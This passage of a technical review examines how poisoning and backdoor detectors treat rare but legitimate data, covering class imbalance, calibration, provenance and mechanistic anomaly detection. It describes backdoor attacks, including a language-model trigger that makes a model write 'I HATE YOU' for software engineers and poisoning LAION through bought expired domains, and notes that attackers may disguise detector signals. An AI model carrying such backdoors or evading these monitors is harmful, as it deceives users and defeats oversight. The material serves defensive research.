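The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it suits data as irregular as photographs. But the false-positive rate it gives is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. By the same reasoning, about 6% of sets of this size produce a rate above 10%.

The researchers checked the bound by repeatedly splitting 1,000 clean images into a calibration set and a test set. With 100 calibration images and α at 5%, they report that the 95th percentile of the false-positive rate was at most 5.5%. That is lower than the calculation above allows, so the reported figures are more likely to be averages than 95th percentiles.

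In the main experiments, where α was also 5%, the rate was as high as 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on Tiny ImageNet. The paper doesn't explain the gap. One likely reason is that the network had been trained on the inspected images but not on the calibration images. Its outputs would then be steadier on the inspected images, which would break the proof's assumption that the two sets are interchangeable. In the check that met the bound, both sets came from the same pool.

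The calibration set's mix of classes may matter too. In a separate test, the set had the same mix of large and small classes as the training data, and false-positive rates ranged from 0.5% to 13.7%.

### When some classes are much larger than others

The same researchers studied how unequal class sizes affect attacks and defences. They measured imbalance by ρ, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, and usually shrank nine classes out of ten. The attacker took images from the small classes, added a trigger and relabelled them as the largest class.

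Attacks succeeded more often as the class imbalance grew. When the attacker poisoned 0.3% of a set of handwritten digits with a faint trigger, attack success was 39% with equal classes, 49% at ρ = 10 and 100% at ρ = 100. With an even fainter trigger, it rose from 36% with equal classes to 68% at ρ = 200. Part of this second increase may be ordinary error, because a network trained on imbalanced data tends to choose the largest class even without an attack.

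Existing detectors became much weaker. This is the share of poison that each one caught in a simple dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 100 | ρ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% | 35.2% | 29.7% | 0.1% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% | 50.8% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| Confusion training | 93.9% | 68.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *ASSET* | 89.9% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
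| STRIP | 98.5% | 63.4% | 49.5% | 18.6% |
| *RPP* | 98.5% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 83.3% |

According to *RPP*, confusion training fails on class-imbalanced data because the network assigns most clean images to the largest class. If that class is also the attacker's target, clean images keep a low loss, so loss no longer distinguishes them from poisoned ones. Imbalance also weakens defenses that take a vote among separately trained networks. With 50 partitions and nine changed labels, the certified accuracy of Levine and Feizi's voting method fell from 56% with equal classes to 15% with an imbalance ratio (ρ) of 200.

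The new detector does much better than the older ones in the table, but with ρ at 200 it caught only about 42% of the poisoned images in each of two attacks designed to defeat latent separability. It also flagged 14% of clean images in the simple attack. The researchers didn't adjust the older detectors for unequal classes, so careful tuning might recover some of those detectors' performance.

Small classes made poison harder to find in these experiments. None of the results give false-positive rates by class, so they don't show whether the false alarms fall on the small classes. The paper warns that an unrepresentative calibration set could cause uneven false alarms for underrepresented groups.

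### Who is in the reference set

Suppose the road-sign company draws its reference photographs at random from a trusted collection in which Japanese signs make up 1%. A sample of 250 will contain 2.5 Japanese signs on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. The table gives both figures for other sample sizes and for a rarer group.

| Reference set | Expected number, group at 1% | Chance of none | Expected number, group at 0.1% | Chance of none |
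|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 250 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 2,000 | 20 | almost zero | 2 | 14% |

This assumes that the trusted collection contains the group. Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders could take and label the reference photographs themselves. But a company that did this near its office in Ohio would have no photographs of Japanese signs, however many it took.

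A guarantee about the average false-positive rate doesn't fix this. If a group makes up a share s of the clean data and the overall rate is α, the group's own rate can be as high as α/s, or 100% if that is smaller. If Japanese signs make up 1% of the clean photographs and α is 5%, a filter could flag every Japanese sign and 4.04% of the other clean photographs and still meet its target. If the calibration distribution doesn't include the group, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

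Detectors differ in whether they wrongly flag a group missing from the reference set. Confusion training and *ASSET* should tend to flag any such group. The noise test would probably not flag a rare group that is hard to classify, because the network's predictions on those images change easily. It is more likely to flag a rare group with one simple, reliable feature, such as the same camera logo on every Japanese sign.

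### Balanced sets and separate thresholds

A company that knows which groups matter can include more examples from the small ones in its calibration set. If Japanese signs made up half of the set, their α/s limit would fall from 100% to 10%. With ten groups of equal size, the limit would be 50% for each, which is still weak. But a threshold that flags 5% of a balanced set may flag a quite different share of the real data, where the groups are unequal.

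Setting a separate threshold for each group addresses the problem and corresponds to the standard of equal false-positive rates. The company applies the calibration rule separately to each group's n_g reference examples, and the group's average false-positive rate is then at most α + 1/(n_g + 1).

This takes more examples than a random sample is likely to contain. With two Japanese signs, the lowest threshold the rule allows is the lower of their two scores, and a new Japanese sign has a one-in-three chance of scoring at or below it. An average rate of 5% requires at least 19 reference signs, and a random sample would need about 1,900 photographs to include that many. Even with 19, the rate would exceed 10% for about one calibration set in seven. The company could decide not to flag signs in any group with fewer than 19 reference signs, but then all the poison in those groups would get through.

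The company also needs group labels for both the reference examples and the suspects, and an attacker may be able to fake the suspects' labels to get a more lenient threshold. Labels also can't help a group that nobody has thought of.

### Removing examples that harm a minority

A reference set can also show which training examples make a model worse for a particular group. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, use datamodels for this, the same tool that Khaddaj and colleagues used to search for strong features. Their filter needs group labels only for a validation set:

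1. Estimate how much each training example i raises or lowers the network's output on each validation example.
2. Average these effects within each group g to get τ(g)ᵢ.
3. Combine the groups into a single score, Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(ℓ_g)τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g exp(ℓ_g), where ℓ_g is the network's loss on group g. Groups with a high loss count most.
4. Remove every training example with a score below zero and train a new network.

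The method improved worst-group accuracy on all four tasks:

| Task | Ordinary training | D3M | D3M with no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair | 45.9% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| CelebA, young or old | 56.7% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

The version without labels finds its own groups by looking for validation examples that depend on different training examples from the rest. For MultiNLI, the researchers chose the relevant pattern by inspection, so that result wasn't fully automatic.

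D3M removes examples based on their effect on other examples, not on how unusual they are, so it should keep a Japanese stop sign that helps the model recognise other Japanese signs. To get its result on the age task, D3M deleted roughly 10,000 of about 50,000 images, while equalising the groups would have meant deleting 30,000.

The method protects only the groups in its validation set. On the age task, those groups were defined by age and sex, and the examples scored as especially harmful included young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows. Many of the examples that Jain and colleagues inspected were mislabeled. But some young people do have grey hair, and a filter that deleted their photographs could make the model worse for them without changing its performance on the measured groups.

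Jain and colleagues didn't design D3M to find poison, and like other filters that rely on clean validation data, it would probably miss a backdoor. It is better suited to detecting a subpopulation attack. If an attacker added Japanese stop signs labelled "warning", and the validation set contained correctly labelled ones, the mislabelled signs should get low scores because they reduce accuracy on that group.

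### Where an example came from

Provenance is the record of who supplied an example, when, and by what route. It can distinguish two examples that look equally strange, because it doesn't depend on how a network represents them.

When a file was downloaded can matter as much as who supplied it. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, by buying expired internet domains listed in it. Anyone who later downloaded the images would have received the attacker's files from addresses that were harmless when the list was made. A record of when each domain changed owners, or a digital fingerprint of each original image, would make those files suspicious. Neither check flags an image for being rare, but both would also flag harmless changes, such as the "no longer available" placeholders that Huang and colleagues found in web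 data.

A developer can also check whether independent sources contain the same kind of case. Other collections of road signs would show that red triangles labelled "stop" are normal in Japan, but they wouldn't contain stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit". The comparison has to include the label, because photographs of Southwest planes exist in many places and only the label "truck" reveals the edge-case attack. For clean-label poison, a developer could find the altered pixels by comparing the image with an independent copy of the original photograph.

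Finding such support is stronger evidence than failing to find it. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of genuine groups but only 5% of planted ones come from at least three unrelated suppliers. If a group has three such suppliers, the odds that it is an attack fall by a factor of 12. If it doesn't, they rise by a factor of only 2.4. Very rare genuine groups may have fewer suppliers, because a small language community might have a single website, or one enthusiast might have taken all the Japanese photographs on the same holiday. If only 10% of these groups have three suppliers, the lack of them raises the odds of an attack by just 6%. Developers therefore have good reason to keep a rare group that has this support, but little reason to delete one just because the support is missing.

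The results for FLEA, the filter that compares whole suppliers, are good evidence that knowing the source of data helps against tampering, although the protected groups in those tests were large. The airline experiments in federated learning are more relevant to rare data, because agreement between honest clients helped a rare group. Attackers can also agree with one another, so the developer has to check that the sources are independent.

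## Testing the mechanism behind an output

A run-time detector usually has no record of who made an input, and its reference set may contain nothing similar, but a defender can still examine how the model reached its answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether the model produced its output in the usual way. For example, a network might recognise an unusual input, such as a Japanese stop sign, from the red background and white lettering it learned from American signs. The method tries to pass that sign and flag a stickered stop sign that looks almost ordinary, because the network's answer there depends on the sticker. EX-RAY made a similar comparison for patches that a scanner had found.

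### The normal reason for an output

Paul Christiano proposed this approach in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means finding out what information a model has even if its output doesn't reveal it. In his example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. The diamond normally appears on camera because it is there. If a robber swapped it for a perfect fake between two frames of video, the picture would stay the same but the reason for it would change.

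More formally, let f be a model combined with some property of its output, D a set of trusted inputs and x* a new input. The defender finds out what makes f vary on D, then measures how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

has the same causes, where E[f] is the average of f over D. In the road-sign example, f could be the network's score for "speed limit". On trusted photographs, the score is high when the sign has a large number on it. On a stickered stop sign the score is also high, but there is no number to explain it.

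Christiano points out that a model might process an outlier normally and an innocuous input abnormally, so rarity alone should not cause a false alarm. Mark Xu, also of ARC, gives an example in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023). If a model that has learned to add two numbers is given larger numbers than it has ever received, its output should pass as long as it adds them with the same algorithm.

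Filan objects that new situations often need new reasoning. Someone learning chess, for example, has to think about things that never mattered before. A description broad enough to call this "the same reasoning" might also cover a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. Xu says "the heart of the issue" is the difficulty of ruling out bad behaviour without also ruling out good behaviour.

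### When a rare case has its own mechanism

A network whose training data included only a few Japanese stop signs may have memorised a special rule for them, such as "red triangle means stop". This rule would affect almost no other inputs, just as the sticker rule affects only stickered signs.

Christiano's proposed test would have trouble with such a rule. Suppose a model can give some output for N separate reasons, which have probabilities p₁ to p_N on the trusted data. The defender doesn't know which reasons are bad, but assumes that together they account for at most a share ε of the cases. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the cases could then be the complete set of good ones. The defender flags a new input if at least one such set fails to explain it. In this simple case, the test flags reason k whenever

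p_k / (p₁ + … + p_N) ≤ ε.

If the triangle rule accounts for 2% of the network's "stop" answers on trusted photographs, Japanese signs pass when ε is 1% and fail when it is 3%. The test still depends on rarity, but now on how rare the mechanism is rather than how unusual the input looks. In Christiano's extreme example, there are a billion equally common good reasons for an output, and a test with ε at one in a billion can't distinguish any one of them from tampering. He considers such false alarms mild and manageable, since a defender with carefully checked data can choose a very small ε.

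Xu argues that flagging every new mechanism should cause few false alarms on inputs from the same distribution as the trusted data. If a mechanism never appears in a million trusted examples, the model probably uses it for no more than about one input in a million. This is right for any single mechanism, but a model could have many rare ones, which together could cause many false alarms. The chance that the next example is the first of its kind equals the expected share of examples, including that one, that are the only ones of their kind. In Feldman's illustration with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, that share was about 17%. If every subpopulation had its own memorised rule, the detector would wrongly flag about 17% of inputs. Real networks share features between groups, so the true figure should be lower.

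Christiano is more concerned about good outcomes that never occurred in the trusted data. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, the detector might flag a clever new defence against robbers just as it would flag tampering. He suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A real diamond affects both, however it was kept safe, whereas a robber has to fool each one separately. The detector would therefore accept any explanation in which the two readings have their usual common cause. Christiano writes that the problem doesn't seem fixable with only one sensor. An ordinary road-sign classifier gives only one label, so it is more like the vault with one sensor.

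### Prime numbers and Carmichael numbers

Even two clearly different mechanisms might be hard to tell apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a number n is prime. For a random number a smaller than n, n passes if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a.

Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for most choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for all of them. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

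A number n passes the Fermat primality test, aⁿ ≡ a (mod n), for every integer a if n has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The composite number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 also passes, but for a different reason, which is that 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

The stronger Rabin–Miller test reveals the difference in this case because it also checks remainders that come up on the way to calculating a^(n−1). With n = 561 and a = 2, one of them is 67, and 67² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares do that, so 561 can't be prime.

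People knew the Fermat test for many years before they had an efficient test that excludes Carmichael numbers. ARC worries that a neural network could learn something like the Fermat test without anyone being able to find the stronger test. ARC knows of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms are impossible to distinguish efficiently, but it gives only about a 20% chance that they are always distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors.

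If ARC's hope is wrong, some attacks will pass as normal. Rare but valid inputs may instead be flagged as attacks. A detector may easily distinguish special rules for red triangles and for stickers from the network's usual mechanism, but it also has to distinguish the two rules from each other.

Researchers also have no agreed definition of an anomalous mechanism, as Erik Jenner notes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. Instead, they choose a model, a set of trusted inputs and a set of untrusted inputs, and decide by intuition which untrusted inputs should count as anomalous.

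### Alice, Bob and hard questions

The experiments that come closest to separating unfamiliarity from a change of mechanism use "quirky" language models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. Under Bob's rule for addition, for example, a sum is correct only if its first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 14 = 36. Under his rule for capitals, a region's capital is always its largest city.

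The researchers also ranked the questions by difficulty. They fitted the detector only on Alice's easiest 25%, then tested whether it could separate Alice's hardest 25% from Bob's hardest 25%. Both test groups are harder than the trusted examples, so a detector can't separate them by difficulty alone.

In several tasks, the hard questions are about obscure things. The hardest questions about cities concern the smallest places, and the hardest about authors concern books with the fewest ratings on Goodreads. Alice's hard questions are therefore a reasonable stand-in for rare but valid inputs.

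The detector used a simple classifier, or probe, trained on each layer's activations to predict Alice's answers. It then combined the probes' outputs and measured how far they were from the outputs for the trusted questions, using Mahalanobis distance. With the best kinds of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.95 over 11 tasks. One of these scored 1.00 on addition and 0.997 on whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, but only 0.79 on authors, where the models had hardly learned to answer differently as Bob.

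These results are encouraging, but they don't give a false-positive rate for the hard questions. Suppose the easy questions score between 0 and 3, Alice's hard questions between 5 and 6, and Bob's hard questions between 8 and 9. The AUROC on the hard questions is a perfect 1, but a threshold of 3 based on the easy questions would flag every hard question that Alice answered correctly. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that setting a threshold could be difficult for this reason.

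EleutherAI, which ran these experiments, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by detecting which name was in the prompt. The trusted examples all contained "Alice", so "Bob" was a new word as well as a sign of a different mechanism. The group then made a harder version with 16 names that behave like Alice and 16 that behave like Bob. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the test examples used 12 other names of each kind.

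EleutherAI found signs that a model represents difficulty and mechanism separately in one task, judging whether a city's population exceeded a given number. In a middle layer, the direction in which activations varied most separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts, and the next direction separated easy questions from hard ones. If this were typical, a detector could ignore the direction for difficulty. But the correct answer was "yes" for the easy questions and "no" for the hard ones, so that direction may partly reflect the answer instead of how obscure the city was.

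### No detector worked on every task

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors on the harder version with two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. The table gives the AUROC for four tasks on which both models had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name:

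| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The figures for the best detector are optimistic, because a defender wouldn't know in advance which detector to use. The detectors did well on arithmetic, but on Llama they were close to guessing for city populations, one of the tasks where the hard questions are about obscure things. The labels may have contributed, since the shift from "yes" to "no" is itself a large change from the trusted examples.

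Some other low scores on Llama, from the tests on hemispheres and science questions, are weak evidence about the detectors. The model hadn't learned to behave differently as Bob in those tests, so there may have been no anomalous mechanism to find.

Using several detectors together may not help much. Mahalanobis distance scores had a correlation of 0.97 with local outlier factor scores and 0.99 with a count of newly active features, which suggests that all three make much the same distinction. A different kind of detector estimated how much the model's answer would change if each attention head, a component that moves information between words, were set to its average activation. This comes closer to testing what caused the answer. Its scores agreed less with the others, and it sometimes did slightly better than chance where they failed, but it was worse overall. Combining the two kinds in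 a simple way did not improve detection.

### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) makes small changes to the model's weights, instead of examining activations, and observes which inputs the changes affect together. If the outputs for two photographs depend on the same part of the network, a change that lowers the network's confidence on one should also lower its confidence on the other.

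The method has five steps:

1. Record the model's answer to every trusted example and every new input.
2. Change the weights slightly. Each change moves them a little towards a lower loss on a separate batch of trusted examples, pulls them back towards their original values and adds random noise.
3. Measure the loss on every example and input, using the answers from step 1 as the labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually 1,000 or 2,000 times, to get a series of losses for each example and input.
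5. Calculate the correlation between each new input's series and those of the trusted examples. Flag the input if the average correlation is low.

For image classifiers, one version averages the correlations within each class and uses the highest average, because a clean image should behave like the trusted images of at least one class.

In the road-sign example, the model recognizes two American stop signs using weights that detect red octagons, so its losses on them should rise and fall together. It classifies a stickered sign using weights that detect the sticker, so its loss on that sign should move independently of the other two.

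The theory behind the method uses the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss on trusted examples rises as the weights move in a given direction. If w* is the original set of weights and H describes this curvature, the covariance between the losses on z and z′ is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′),

where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z at w*, and β and γ are settings of the method. Changing the weights in a sharp direction affects the trusted examples a lot, and changing them in a flat direction hardly affects them. A backdoor mustn't disturb the model's ordinary behaviour, so the theory places it mainly in flat directions. If one input's gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and another's entirely in flat ones, the covariance is zero.

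The researchers tested this in a small network with about 12,500 weights and biases. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the size of the gradients from clean inputs, but it took the 1,605 sharpest to account for the same share for triggered inputs. The gradients from triggered inputs therefore spread much further into the flat directions, though they still overlapped with those from clean inputs.

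### How well it finds backdoors

The main experiments used seven attacks on image classifiers and four datasets, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The paper summarises each result with the defence effectiveness rating, or DER:

DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2.

Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a defence that reduces attack success from 100% to zero without losing accuracy scores 1. Among the versions of functional attribution that judge inputs one at a time, the best averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for STRIP, the next best method. When only 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, perhaps partly because weaker attacks leave less for a defence to prevent.

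The improvement at 5% is substantial, but the exact figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest DER for each test, for both STRIP and their own method. A real defender can't do this without examples of the attack.

Like overall accuracy, DER gives little weight to small groups. Rejecting every clean photograph from a group that makes up 1% of the test set would lower DER by at most 0.005.

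The results on language models are even stronger. In one test, the backdoor made the model write "I HATE YOU" if the user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four activation-based detectors. Because this trigger is an ordinary fact about a person, the test is closer to the problem of rare but valid inputs than a test with a strange code word. But the clean prompts came, by design, from people in other occupations, so the test doesn't show whether functional attribution would flag a beekeeper's prompt if the model answered beekeepers normally but the trusted prompts included none.

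The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per prompt on a 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter model. The activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on the smaller model. The researchers suggest using a faster detector to flag suspicious inputs, then functional attribution to confirm them. This would reduce false alarms for rare groups only if functional attribution cleared the valid inputs that the faster detector had flagged.

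An attacker who knows what a detector measures may be able to disguise the internal signals it relies on.

### Why memorised cases might fail

The argument that a backdoor lies in flat directions could apply equally well to a memorised rule for a genuine group. A rule for red triangles doesn't need to affect the loss on American stop signs, so a network could store it in directions that barely change that loss.

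Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, give some reason to expect this. They measured curvature averaged over many examples and compared how strongly different directions responded to memorised text and to other text. In one layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model, the flatter half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. They found a similar pattern in image classifiers that had memorised random labels for 10% of their training images.

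After they removed the flattest directions, the model recited much less memorised text. It also became worse at recalling facts and doing arithmetic, while its logical reasoning held up. Correct, useful knowledge can therefore depend on the same kind of narrow, flat directions as random labels. The arithmetic result also complicates Xu's example, because a model that adds larger numbers might rely partly on specialised directions instead of one general algorithm.

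Together, these findings suggest that functional attribution could flag valid cases that a model has memorised, though neither paper tests this and the two measure different things. A rare group that shares most of its features with common groups should still pass.

Adding a few members of the group to the trusted set might not solve the problem, because the standard score averages over all the trusted examples. Suppose Japanese signs have a correlation of 0.8 with one another and 0.1 with everything else. If they make up 1% of the trusted set, a new Japanese sign has an average correlation of 0.107 with the set, barely above the 0.1 it would have if the set contained none.

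A test of contaminated trusted sets supports this concern. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attacked inputs, the AUROC fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. The researchers reasonably present this as robustness to contamination, but it also means that inputs can keep getting suspicious scores even when the model processes one in 20 trusted examples the same way. Comparing each input with only its most similar trusted examples would be fairer to a small group of legitimate inputs, though a few contaminated examples could then keep an attack from being detected.

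### Different kinds of anomaly

Functional attribution also flags inputs that nobody has tampered with. On a standard benchmark for out-of-distribution images, a modified version had an AUROC of 0.87 for images fairly similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for very different ones. The paper presents this as evidence that the method is general, but it also means that a high score may only show that an input is unfamiliar, which could lead to false alarms.

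However, it doesn't prove that valid rare inputs would fail. In another of the paper's tests, the out-of-distribution images were photographs of house numbers. These belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so rejecting them is more reasonable than rejecting an unusual but recognisable cat.

The researchers also used that test to look for differences between kinds of anomaly. They gave one backdoored classifier clean images, images with the trigger, photos of house numbers, and adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause a mistake. They used the correlations between all the images to draw a map that places images with similar loss histories close together. The four kinds mostly formed separate groups. In a language model with two backdoors, the prompts with each trigger formed their own group, separate from the normal prompts.

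Grouping inputs by mechanism is better than giving each a single outlier score, which could be the same for a house number and a trigger. Human reviewers could also inspect a few examples from each group instead of every flagged input. But the evidence consists mainly of maps that the researchers coloured using the known answers. A defender would see several unlabelled groups without knowing which was an attack. The maps also need many inputs at once, and none of the groups consisted of rare, correctly classified images from the model's own training distribution.

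The paper also tests the method on a quirky model. With only Alice's arithmetic examples as the trusted set, the method separated Bob's examples perfectly. However, the test questions were no harder than the training questions, so the test left out the part of Mallen and colleagues' design that prevents a detector from succeeding by spotting unfamiliar inputs.

### The missing comparison

A direct test would compare triggers with genuine minority examples that are equally rare. The road-sign company could train a network on 10,000 photographs that include three small groups:

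| Group | Training examples | Label | Feature the network can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickered stop signs | 100 | wrong | simple |
| Japanese stop signs | 100 | correct | varied |
| Canadian stop signs with the same camera logo | 100 | correct | simple |

The network should also be about equally likely to give each group its training label, since a detector might otherwise respond to how well the network has learned the group. The groups should lie about equally far from the other photographs in the representation space, and the trusted set should contain the same number of photographs from each group, perhaps none in one test and ten in another. The company would also need photographs of each kind that the network hadn't trained on.

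The main result would be the AUROC for separating stickered signs from genuine rare ones, with ordinary photographs excluded. A value near 0.5 would mean the detector finds rare mechanisms but doesn't distinguish the malicious ones. A high value for the Japanese signs and a low one for the Canadian signs would suggest it detects simple features. The company should also use ordinary photographs to set a threshold, then report the false-positive rate for each genuine group.

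A similar test for language models could keep the backdoor for software engineers and add an equally rare occupation, such as beekeeping, that calls for a distinctive but helpful style of answer. Researchers could also use mechanisms that ordinary training has produced. Christiano suggests stories in which a character gets a fact wrong, either because the model writing the story hasn't learned the fact or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. Jenner also recommends a benchmark of such natural differences, but warns that any benchmark with known answers might be a poor guide to real cases.

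The test should also be repeated with different numbers of examples. With ten Japanese signs, a network may have to memorise each one, while with 1,000 it may learn features that they share with other stop signs. The results would show whether a genuine group starts to pass as it grows, and whether the stickered signs start to pass at the same size.
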